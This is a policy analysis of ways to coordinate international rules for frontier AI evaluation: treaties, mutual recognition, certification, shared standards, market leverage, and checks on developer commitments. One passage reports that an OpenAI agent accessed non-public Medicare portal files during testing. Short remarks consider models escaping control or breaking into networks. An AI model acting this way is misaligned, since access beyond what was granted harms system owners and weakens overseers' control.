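The ban would cover any new model trained on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations, but people could keep using existing models. To prevent secret training, the draft forbids anyone from keeping the equivalent of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would affect many universities and medium-sized firms as well as large developers. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because these could make a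 small training run as dangerous as a large one is today.

The evaluation rule would serve no purpose under this draft, since developers could not train the models it is meant to test. Scher and colleagues think that nobody, including an international standards body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. If they are right, a model could pass every test and still escape control after release. Governments that find this too pessimistic can still learn from the draft's revision process, which limits how many states must agree to a change so that members can move the thresholds as training methods improve.

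The draft also has large drawbacks, several of which it acknowledges. Adopting it would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, and could expose sensitive information to inspectors. The draft also acknowledges that the political will for it does not exist yet, and proposes reaching the full agreement in stages.

### Mutual recognition of tests and audits

Under mutual recognition, one state accepts another's approval or test as meeting its own rules. The agreement binds regulators and gives companies no new duties, so each state's own law must already require the approval or test. If Canada and the EU both required independent evaluation, a developer in Toronto could have its model tested once, by an evaluator Canada had approved. The EU's AI Office would accept the report, but it could still order the model off the European market.

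The EU and the United States already do something similar with inspections of medicine factories. Each side decides for itself which medicines people may buy, but they rely on each other's inspectors to check how factories make them. They first had to agree which products to include, and each had to be satisfied that the other's inspectors were good enough. Under the agreement, published on EUR-Lex, the EU assesses whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is equivalent to its own authorities, and the FDA assesses whether each European authority is capable.

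The United States and the European Union signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 but never fully put its annex on medicines into practice. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), a revised annex took effect in November 2017. By then, the FDA had approved the authorities of only some member states, including France, Italy and Spain. It approved the last one, Slovakia's, in July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement. It did not finish approving authorities for veterinary medicines until May 2026.

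Since July 2019, importers of American medicines into the EU have no longer had to repeat tests on each batch if the manufacturer has already done them in the United States. But recognition does not yet cover human vaccines or medicines still in clinical trials, and either side may inspect a factory in the other's territory at any time.

The gap for medicines in trials matters because unreleased models are at a similar stage. An evaluator may have a few weeks with a new model that the developer is still changing, whereas a factory inspector sees a production line that will run much the same way next year. If the developer retrains the model after a Canadian evaluation, the EU would need to know whether the report still applies. The parties would have to agree on how large a change requires a new test and what happens if two evaluators disagree.

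They would also have to agree on which models need a test, and existing laws give them little to start from. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 17 of the 20 jurisdictions it compared define the general-purpose AI they govern. Only the EU and South Korea combine a definition with a numerical trigger such as a compute threshold. The other 15 rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. A developer could therefore be required to test a model in one country and be unsure whether another country requires it too.

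Mutual recognition between the EU and the United States is not yet possible, because no American law requires developers to have a model tested before release. The Illinois act requires yearly audits, but not pre-release testing. Governments could start assessing each other's evaluators now, as the EU and the FDA did through pilot schemes before 2017, so that recognition could begin sooner once the laws exist. Mutual recognition is therefore a good way to spare developers repeated tests, but it cannot get a reluctant state to require testing.

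### Jurisdictional certification

Jurisdictional certification is meant to bring in reluctant states by making their access to markets depend on their laws. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states instead of companies. It would set minimum standards and check whether each state had put them into law and could enforce them. Member states would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to export AI chips to those states.

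For the evaluation rule, the organization would first write a standard under which states must require developers to have their models evaluated. Norway, for example, would pass a law, and the organization would examine the law and the regulator responsible for it. Once Norway was certified, its companies could sell AI products in other certified states. Norwegian law would impose the duty on developers, and a Norwegian official would enforce it. A small state without the necessary experts could ask the organization to monitor its companies, but it would still have to impose any penalties itself.

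Civil aviation works in roughly this way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but if the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. China and the EU have related policies, so airlines from a state that neglects safety may lose access to the largest markets.

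The rules on money laundering come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989. The FATF has 40 recommendations on matters such as how banks identify their customers. It assesses whether a state has the right laws and whether officials achieve results with them. It puts states with serious weaknesses on a public "grey" or "black" list, and banks elsewhere then treat business with them as riskier. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. They add that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure.

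Both systems took years to develop their means of enforcement. In 1944, 52 governments negotiated the treaty that founded ICAO in little more than a month, but the United States began assessing other countries' oversight only in 1992, and ICAO's compulsory audits started in 1999. The FATF published its recommendations in 1990 and its first list of uncooperative states and territories in 2000. Trager and colleagues hoped that governments would agree on the structure of an AI organization within six months of a global summit. Three years after the Bletchley summit, leaders were still proposing to explore the idea of such an organization.

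The strongest part of the proposal is its answer to the collective-action problem. A state that stays out of an ordinary agreement often goes unpunished, because punishing it takes political will. Under certification, a state could lose its own certificate if it failed to restrict trade with outsiders, so enforcement would happen by default. This penalty could change the result in the five-state example. Trager and colleagues cite Hoffman and colleagues (2022), who found that treaties mostly fail to achieve their aims but work better when trade or finance provisions back them.

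A trade penalty is less certain to work for AI than for aviation. An airport can refuse a plane, but a customs officer inspecting a car cannot tell whether the manufacturer used an uncertified model to help design its brakes. Hosted models and published weights do not pass through customs. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export rules would have to change. They think restrictions based on an international standard would probably survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization (WTO), but whether WTO rules apply to AI is open to debate.

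The difficulty would be bigger if the United States refused to join. Certified states would have to turn away products made with most of the best Western models. European hospitals and banks would lose tools they use every day, while American developers would lose only their foreign customers, so European governments would probably make exceptions soon. Losing a market as large as the EU would still hurt American companies, but the threat of exclusion would work only if they believed Europe would carry it out.

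Trager and colleagues also warn that if a key state left, others might follow, and the rule requiring members to enforce the restrictions could collapse. The organization might also need companies' technical secrets to write good standards, and states with leading developers would be reluctant to share them. The proposal reduces this risk by leaving inspections to national regulators. Scher and colleagues later raised a more basic objection. Certification is only as good as the standard behind it, and they doubt that any standards body could write one that makes advanced AI safe. Still, their draft would ban training above 10^24 operations, the same level that Trager and colleagues give as an example of where licensing could begin.

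### Shared standards that national laws cite

Governments can also agree on a technical standard without signing a treaty. Experts from several countries write the standard, political leaders endorse it, and each state puts it into its own law. Developers then have nearly the same duties in each of these countries, under national law and with national penalties.

Banking regulators have coordinated for decades through a committee whose decisions have no legal force. Central banks from the main industrial countries set up the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in 1974, after the failure of a German bank caused losses abroad. In 1988 the committee agreed that internationally active banks should have capital, meaning funds such as shareholders' money that can absorb losses, worth at least 8% of their assets after adjusting for risk. A bank needed £8 million of capital for £100 million of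 ordinary business loans, but £4 million for the same amount of home mortgages, which the committee counted as half as risky.

The committee gave countries until the end of 1992 to apply the standard, and more than 100 eventually adopted it. Nobody could force them to, but they had good reasons. American and British regulators had agreed on a common approach in 1987, and foreign banks that wanted to do business in New York and London could expect to have to meet it.

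After the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders created the Financial Stability Board at their London summit in April 2009. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, coordinates their reforms, and reports to the G20 on which members have carried them out. It cannot make law. Andy Burnham has this arrangement in mind for his Manchester Compact.

The later Basel standards show that members can delay what they have agreed without breaking international law. The Basel Committee agreed the last major part of its response to the 2008 financial crisis in December 2017. The EU began to apply most of it in January 2025, and Britain postponed its own start to January 2027. American regulators published a draft in July 2023, but banks opposed it so strongly that the regulators decided to rewrite it. The committee publishes assessments of how closely its members follow the standards,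 and in 2014 it rated the EU "materially non-compliant", but the EU could accept the embarrassment and keep its rules.

A group of testing institutes could apply this method to frontier models by writing a standard for independent evaluation. It might specify which dangerous abilities to test, how many attempts a model gets at each task and how much access the evaluator needs. National laws would then require developers to have their models evaluated under that standard. The AI Act is designed to use standards in a similar way, since a developer that follows an officially accepted European standard counts as meeting the duties that standard covers. European standards bodies would have to adopt the international standard before it could have this effect under the Act.

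Legislators would have to decide which edition of the standard to cite. If a British law cited the 2027 edition, evaluators might still have to use its tests in 2029, even if models could pass them easily by then. If the law cited whatever edition was current, an international committee could change British companies' duties without a vote in Parliament. The best compromise is to let a national regulator adopt each new edition, much as the Tony Blair Institute recommends for the technical details of a British frontier law.

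Before any of this could work, Britain would need the kind of law and regulator that it already had for banks in 2008.

### Speed, legal force and revision compared

| Form | Speed in the precedent | Legal force of the evaluation rule | How members revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The AI Convention was open for almost 27 months by December 2026 without enough ratifications | Binds states once in force, and usually companies once national law follows | Usually every member must accept a change |
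| Mutual recognition | 21 years from the first EU-US agreement to full coverage of human medicines, or 20 months from the revised annex | Binds regulators to accept each other's tests; the duty to test must already exist | A joint committee can widen the scope, as it did for veterinary medicines |
| Jurisdictional certification | ICAO's treaty took about a month to negotiate, but compulsory audits began 55 years later | National law binds companies; states that lack the law lose access to markets | The organization changes its standards, and states follow to keep their certificates |
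| Shared standard | About four years from the first Basel standard to its deadline; nine or more for the latest one in Britain | None until a national law cites it, then the full force of that law | The committee issues a new edition, and each state adopts it |

A shared standard is the most promising place to start for the evaluation rule. Institutes could write one within a year or two, it could fit a duty that already exists in EU law, and the Paris signatories have promised a common evaluation framework. Evaluators could also correct early mistakes without reopening a treaty. But a state can ignore the standard or adopt only half of it. Mutual recognition would give some states a reason to apply it faithfully, since their developers would avoid a second test, but this benefit is small for a country whose developers sell mostly at home.

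A treaty would be more useful later, to protect a rule that several states already apply. A new government could drop a national testing law within months, whereas withdrawing from a treaty requires formal notice and annoys allies. The treaty would have to be short. ICAO's founding treaty leaves technical standards to annexes, which ICAO's council can change by a two-thirds vote, and a state that cannot comply must tell the others. An AI treaty could likewise require that models be evaluated and leave the tests to an annex.

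Certification would put the most pressure on states that refuse, but the threat to cut trade would have little effect unless members controlled a large share of the market. Members would also need a tested standard to certify against, and governments that began with certification would not yet have agreed on one.

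## Which states need to take part

An agreement's effectiveness depends heavily on whether the developers' home states join it. The AI Index's count of notable models is a rough guide to which states those are. The allies in that count are the United States, South Korea, France, Canada and Britain.

| Members | Notable models of 2025 from member states | What the agreement could do | What it would miss |
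|---|---|---|---|
| Allies without the United States | 8 of 95 | Set conditions for selling in members' markets; share tests and incident reports | Most training and internal use of frontier models |
| Allies and the United States | 58 of 95 | Also regulate how most Western models are trained | Chinese developers, including those that publish weights |
| Allies, the United States and China | 88 of 95 | Reach nearly all leading developers through their home states | Little on paper, but members would have to trust or check one another |

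Many notable models are not at the frontier, so the allies' share of frontier models is probably smaller still.

In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, published by the London think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but only if the United States and China take part. The argument is strong for that danger, because a model that escapes from a laboratory in one country can reach computers in any other. Other aims need fewer members. Five governments can warn each other about incidents on their own, and a group of large customers can demand tests of the models it buys.

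### Market access as leverage

Even states with few developers have customers that developers want. Suppose a developer has revenue of 100 a year, of which 30 comes from the member states. After the costs of serving those customers, it keeps 40% of that 30, a profit of 12. If compliance costs 5, the developer complies and keeps 7. If compliance costs 15, it does better by withdrawing from those states, because complying would cost more than the 12 it earns there.

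The result changes with the size of the group:

| Revenue from member states | Profit at stake | Rule that costs 5 | Rule that costs 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Withdraws | Withdraws |
| 15 | 6 | Complies | Withdraws |
| 30 | 12 | Complies | Withdraws |
| 40 | 16 | Complies | Complies |

This is a good argument for common rules even without the United States. Suppose a developer would lose 2 units of income by leaving any one of six states, and meeting a rule costs 5. If each state writes its own rule, the developer leaves all six, because it would be paying 5 to protect 2 in each. If the states agree on one rule that the developer can meet once, it pays 5 to protect 12 and stays.

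The 40% margin leaves out the cost of training the model, because the developer pays that whether or not it sells in these countries. A company that loses money overall can therefore still have a lot to lose in a particular market. It may also accept a loss there for a year or two if it expects sales to grow or fears that a rival would take its customers.

Members would also lose if a developer left. If their hospitals, banks and other customers pay 30 for services worth 50 to them, those customers lose 20 when the developer leaves, which is more than the developer loses. The developer may guess that the members' governments will give in first. But if a rival offers services worth 45 at the same price, the customers lose only 5 by switching, and the governments can more easily stand firm. A state with alternatives to the leading American models is in a better position to regulate them.

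Italy acted alone in 2023, when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country, then restored it about four weeks later after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. Italy was a small market, but the changes were easy to make, so the episode is weak evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a rule that delayed its best model by several months.

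### Why a rule on training reaches further than a rule on release

Instead of complying everywhere or leaving, a developer can make a separate version for the member states. If a safeguard would cost 15 to apply worldwide but only 5 to apply to the members' version, the developer will choose the separate version. Only people in the member states will then get the safeguard.

Rules that cover only releases within member states are fine for some risks. If members worry that a model gives their citizens bad medical advice, requiring a safer version in their own countries solves most of the problem. Such rules work badly for cyberattacks. Suppose members require an independent evaluation that takes six weeks, and the developer releases its model in the United States on 1 March and in the member states in mid-April. From 1 March, a criminal outside the group can use the model to attack a hospital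 in a member state.

A rule on training is different because the developer trains the model once for all its markets. If members require outside evaluators to check how the developer protects the weights during training, that check covers the model it sells in the United States as well as in Europe. The developer could train a second model just for the members, but that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system. In practice, it has to follow the rule for its whole business or give up the members' market.

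This makes training rules more effective and also harder to impose. At the same 40% margin everywhere, the developer in the example makes a total profit of 40, of which 12 comes from sales to members. It would comply with a training rule that cost it 4, but withdraw if the rule cost it 16. With equal margins, a group that buys 30% of a developer's output can't impose a training rule that costs the developer more than 30% of its profit. Limits on the pace of development could easily cost that much if American and Chinese rivals did not have to follow them.

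Members have no inspectors in American laboratories, so they would have to require evidence about training as a condition of sale. The EU's AI Act already sets a similar condition by requiring developers that put a general-purpose model on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, wherever they trained the model.

Some dangers arise before a model is released. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. A government review found that it had not accessed sensitive personal data. Biometric Update reports that this incident, like the one at Hugging Face, happened during testing. A rule that applied only to releases would not have covered it. Australia could make OpenAI's sales there depend on how the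 company contains its tests, but the Australian market is small, so it would need partners.

### The Brussels effect and American trade threats

Companies often follow EU rules worldwide without any treaty requiring it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect and set out its conditions in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). It requires a large market, a capable regulator and strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that cannot move away as easily as a factory or a bank account, such as sales to consumers. Finally, the company must find it impractical to treat the regulated market separately.

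The EU meets the first conditions for frontier models reasonably well, but the last, that making a separate version for the EU is too expensive, is doubtful. When the EU required phones to use a common charging port, Apple changed the iPhone everywhere because making two kinds of phone is expensive. When the EU required it to allow rival app stores, Apple at first allowed them only in the EU, since software can check where a customer is. A hosted AI model is closer to the app store. In 2024 Meta went further and kept its new models that could process images out of the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

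Bradford's conditions therefore support the distinction between release and training. European rules on what a model may do for its users will often have no effect outside Europe, while rules on how a company secures or documents a training run are more likely to spread. Documentation rules spread most easily, because a company that has written a safety framework for the EU has little reason to write a weaker one for Canada.

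Her account is mainly about companies, as is the calculation above, which leaves out what the developer's home government might do. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August he threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he said discriminated against American companies. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative named European firms, including SAP and Mistral AI, that could face fees or restrictions in retaliation for EU digital rules.

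Threats like these make a rule less valuable to member states but don't affect whether a developer would accept it. If a rule prevents harm worth 4 to a state and an American tariff would cost that state 6, the state will drop the rule even though the developer would have accepted it. A single country is easy to threaten this way, but the EU is harder to pressure. It fined the social network X €120 million under its online content law in the same month as the Trade Representative's warning, and it let the Commission's powers over frontier developers take effect in August 2026. Canada might have kept its tax if it had imposed it jointly with the EU and Japan, although nobody can know that.

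### What Washington has refused and what it has signed

The US government has consistently objected to international bodies that would regulate AI. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, complained that many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. Two months later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

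The administration then took this position to the G20, which it chaired in 2026. Stan (2026) reported on 1 September in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that a White House official wanted member countries not to set up new AI oversight bodies. Ministers backed the American position that month in the Carolina Principles, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. China also signed, while European delegates made clear they still had reservations. Britain therefore takes over a G20 whose ministers have just agreed to do without new regulators. A Manchester Compact that relied on existing national bodies would at least not contradict that agreement.

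Trump himself has been blunter, saying that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The United States also spends little on testing AI. Its counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, although the United States has far more developers to test.

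Still, American officials keep coming to the meetings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting in November, although the United States did not sign the Paris Call. A few days later, the United States did sign the San Francisco Declaration, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. According to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, the signatories will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI supply chains rely on. They also call for coordinated action against economic coercion.

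All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American initiative on technology supply chains launched in December 2025. The State Department said at the time that it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries. The group had grown to 24 signatories by the time Brookings published *Middle power AI agency*. The EU joined in late June 2026, after France at first opposed it. Brookings observes that middle powers tend to join an American framework when they have not built their own, even as their distrust of Washington grows.

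So the administration will sign agreements that protect American technology, but so far it has refused those that would put duties on American developers. A rule requiring developers to protect unreleased weights from theft would impose a duty but also protect American technology. The three American state laws already require large developers to explain how they protect these weights, and the EU's Code also covers security. Weight security is the binding duty that the present US administration is most likely to accept. It is much less likely to accept compulsory testing before release, even though six companies agreed to voluntary audits in the White House Accord.

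According to Chatham House research from March 2026, American reluctance has a structural cause that does not depend on who is president. The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and can regulate them at home whenever it likes, so it gains little by tying itself to an international agreement. This argument is right about rules for American companies, but it overlooks what the United States might want from other countries and cannot get by regulating at home, such as tests of Chinese models sold in Europe or early warning of an attack that begins in Japan.

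American states could take part to some extent without the federal government. They cannot make treaties, and the US Constitution requires Congress to consent to their agreements with foreign powers, but they can write laws that match foreign ones. California and Quebec linked their carbon permit markets in 2014 through parallel rules and an agreement between them. The first Trump administration sued to end the link and lost in a federal court in 2020. California, New York and Illinois could similarly align their incident reports with the EU's, unless a federal law barred states from regulating frontier models.

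### The order of June 2026 and "trusted partners"

Coalition members can threaten to stop buying American AI models, but the United States can also block sales to them. Its order in June to suspend foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led the company to switch both models off for 18 days. As written, the order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so it would have covered a Canadian engineer working in New York. Biometric Update notes that it remained unclear how strong the evidence behind the order was and how anyone could have it reviewed.

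Allied governments had mostly thought of American models as products to regulate. After June they also had to consider whether they could rely on access to them. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, describes "a major panic" among AI thinkers outside the United States, who urged their governments to act. He also found that AI was not then a priority for Burnham, who was about to become prime minister.

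The order weakens market access as leverage. If a British bank has built its fraud detection on an American model, the British government will hesitate to do anything that might provoke the US government into cutting the bank off. The order also gives governments a reason to want an agreement, since a treaty or even a firm understanding could require notice, evidence and a right of appeal before one member restricts another's access to models.

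The G7 leaders were working on a "trusted partners" scheme at their summit in Evian the same month, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. If trusted partners kept access to American models in an emergency, in return for testing them and reporting incidents, the scheme would reward states for adopting common rules, and states need such a reward according to the collective-action argument. But if the United States could grant and withdraw the status as it pleased, partners would have one more reason not to regulate American companies. Britain's special access to American models already creates a similar problem.

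### The middle-power strategy and its critics

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known case for the strategy at Davos in January 2026. The former British foreign secretary William Hague quotes Carney's advice to build coalitions issue by issue, among partners with enough in common to act. Britain's technology secretary at the time, Liz Kendall, took the same approach in April when she promised to work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security. She added that nobody should see this as weakening Britain's relationship with the United States, ARY News reported.

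Supporters want middle powers to pool resources that none of them can afford alone. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) prefers "sovereignty by coalition" to what it calls hopeless attempts at self-sufficiency. It says the AI Security Institute gives Britain a standing that cannot be bought. In February, the think tank's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) had also suggested that a country could specialise in one part of the AI supply chain.

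Some allies are already important suppliers to the AI industry. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. In principle, suppliers give these allies more leverage than customers do, because American developers could not replace them for years. But this leverage is much harder to use. ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives Washington a say over their export, and South Korea depends on the United States for its defence. Threatening to withhold chipmaking machines over a dispute about model testing would also be grossly disproportionate. The suppliers' importance is more useful as an unspoken reason for Washington to keep its allies content.

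Burnham's plan for the G20 is the most ambitious version of the strategy. In September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that he presents Britain as an "honest broker" for a global deal. Politico's December account, summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, quotes a senior figure who wants something like a "coalition of the willing". Politico's reporters compare this with the coalition of the same name that supports Ukraine. That coalition has spent nearly two years working on a post-war security arrangement that does not yet exist.

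Some British officials have a two-stage plan. Governments would first agree on technical standards that AI companies could largely oversee themselves, and then reach a formal agreement on regulation, which the officials expect the United States, China or both to resist. The order is sensible because the first stage would be useful even if the second never happened. The plan's weakness is that companies would largely be checking their own compliance until the formal agreement was in place.

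The timetable is tight. The Miami summit will have no separate session on technology, and leaders' negotiators will settle the outline of the Manchester summit at meetings between December and March. Burnham told MPs that November 2027 would be too late to agree on safeguards. Andrew Strait, who worked at the AI Security Institute until August, thinks fully developed standards would take years.

Critics doubt that Britain has the influence for this. An MP from Burnham's own party called the approach a mess and said that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. Marr, in *Andy Burnham's AI ambitions would give even Churchill pause*, supports the aim but objects that control "can't come from one country, certainly not this one". He writes that Trump is not interested, and that even if the United States signed, the problem of China would remain. Sebastian Mallaby,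 a writer interviewed in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), wants regulation urgently but expects Europe to have to follow the American lead.

These critics are right that a middle-power agreement cannot control what happens inside American and Chinese laboratories. But Marr is arguing against a halt to AI, which would let Chinese companies move ahead but which few governments are asking for. A coalition that included the EU could require independent evaluation for models sold in its markets, and the example suggests that developers would comply if the cost was low enough. Britain alone could not count on compliance because its market is much smaller than the EU's, so its best contribution is expertise.

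There is also a precedent for going ahead without the United States. In November 2025 the G20 summit in Johannesburg adopted a declaration that included passages on AI, without American support. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* took this as a sign that cooperation no longer depends on everyone taking part, though it conceded that such declarations are nonbinding. The declaration is weak evidence for that view, because G20 ministers accepted the American position on regulators ten months later.

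### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have begun to deal with each other directly. In September 2026, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency mechanism for telling each other about serious AI incidents. If an American model under test broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government and respond in kind. A warning within the hour could prevent that.

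The mechanism was still not operational before Trump and Xi Jinping's November meeting in Shenzhen, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the two governments relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said they would use the Shenzhen talks to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and how to share methods of testing advanced systems. Other planned talks concerned misuse.

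China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes, according to the same Chatham House research that explains American reluctance. These subjects are therefore limited to ones that don't require such access, such as incident warnings and exchanges of test methods. A limit on training would require it, because neither side would take the other's word that it was complying. If China has to join from the start, the agreement will probably contain only what both governments can accept without inspection.

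The Carolina Principles show how little that can be. TechRepublic attributes China's signature to the benefit both countries get from light rules abroad, which help their companies keep their markets. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, think a crisis could lead to the global coordination that ordinary diplomacy has not produced. They may be right, but governments will want tested methods and working contacts when the crisis comes, and allies can prepare those now.

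An agreement without China would have trouble with Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The developer of such a model may earn nothing from users in the member states, so barring it from their markets would not reduce its profits. Members could still regulate the cloud companies that host the model and the firms that build products with it, but a criminal could avoid those rules by running it on his own machines.

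### Democracies and closed groups

China objects to being left out. A day after the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings and dividing countries along ideological lines.

Ideology does not really divide the existing groups, which include three states governed by hereditary rulers. Bahrain signed the Paris Call, Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration, and the United Arab Emirates signed both the San Francisco Declaration and the Call for Control. The groups also do not form a single bloc. Only Britain and Japan signed both the Paris Call and the San Francisco Declaration, and neither had signed the Call for Control when it appeared. Mao's complaint about exclusion is fairer. A Chinese government might want to join the San Francisco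 Declaration, but the declaration's main purpose is to keep technology away from rivals.

Singapore has suggested an agreement open to all countries. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards in September, Biometric Update reports. It would start with comparable testing methods and incident reports across borders, because he sees distrust between countries as the main obstacle. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration urging the General Assembly to open negotiations. They argue that countries without large developers are adding AI to public services and critical infrastructure but have no say in how companies build it.

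Allied governments could partly answer Mao's objection by admitting any state that applies the rules. The United Arab Emirates would be a useful member, since it has its own developers. But a rule that depends on independent evaluators and whistleblowers works only where people can safely contradict a powerful company. Before accepting test results from Abu Dhabi, the other members would need to know that an evaluator there could publish unfavorable results about a company with close ties to the ruling family.

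## How compliance is checked and enforced

Outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate (Brundage 2026). That is a problem for any agreement, because enforcement depends on outside checks. The developer reports what it did, an outsider tests the model or audits the company, an authority decides whether the company complied, and a penalty follows if it did not. An evaluator who finds that a model gives real help with a biological weapon can do little about it if no official has the power to delay the release.

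| Regime | Who checks the developer | What the checker lacks | Who decides on a breach | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission's AI Office, which can demand documents and evaluate models | Independent information about most claims | The Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the market |
| California and New York | State officials, who read developers' summaries and incident reports | A right to test models | A court, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation; in New York, up to $3 million for a repeat |
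| US federal review before release | A group led by the National Security Agency | A right of access in law | The administration, without published criteria | None in the framework |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | The institute's own testers | A right of access in law | Nobody | None |
| White House Accord | An auditor that each company hires | A common standard | Nobody outside the company | None |
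| Hiroshima reporting framework | Nobody | Any outside check | Nobody | None |

### What companies report about themselves

The Hiroshima framework goes no further than self-reporting. Companies answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the G7's code of conduct, and the OECD publishes the answers online. The framework opened in February 2025. Nineteen organisations had answered by that April, and 31 had answered a revised version by 2 October 2026, according to 春夏冬. Seven were Japanese both times, so the increase came entirely from other countries.

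Readers can learn from these reports whether a company has a policy on, say, testing for hacking skills, how it compares with other companies' policies, and which companies have not answered. They can't tell whether a company followed its policy. One developer might give outside testers six weeks with an unreleased model and another two days with the finished product, and both could truthfully report that outsiders had tested their models. The growth from 19 to 31 is evidence that more companies will describe their practices, but it is weak evidence of how good those practices are.

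In November 2026, three European campaign groups argued in an open letter that the most demanding duties in the EU's AI Act rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims about how much computation they used and what their evaluations found (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Some claims are almost impossible to confirm from outside. Only someone who had seen Anthropic's original schedule could check Dario Amodei's claim, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, that the company delayed the first, largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

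### How well companies kept their promises

The most detailed record of compliance covers eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration collected from AI companies, starting in July 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that eventually signed on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether a company limits which staff can reach its model weights. Two researchers separately searched what the companies had published by the end of 2024 for evidence. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

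| What Wang and colleagues scored | Share of possible points |
|---|---|
| All companies, average | 53.3% |
| OpenAI, the highest | 83.3% |
| Apple, the lowest | 13.3% |
| Marking or tracing generated images and audio | 92.2% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% |
| Security of model weights | 17% |
| Sharing information with governments | 12.5% |

Eleven companies scored zero on the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues give an average of 22.9% for this item in one place, but with eleven companies at zero and none above two points out of three, the average could not exceed 21%.

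A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company with excellent security has reasons to keep the details secret. The high score for marking images and audio overstates compliance, because companies that make neither passed automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 83.9%.

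Every company published what its models can do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that let the US government examine their models directly, and only they showed that they had tested for every danger the commitments listed. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Some of those ten hardly develop models, so part of the gap may exist because the commitments didn't fit their work.

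The promises made at the 2024 Seoul summit did worse in a stricter assessment. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Most companies had not set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or named the capabilities at which they would pause development. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

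In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute asked independent experts to grade seven developers. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that surpasses people. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and grades like these involve more judgement than yes-or-no questions do. But the three assessments used different methods, and all found that companies had done much less than their public commitments suggested.

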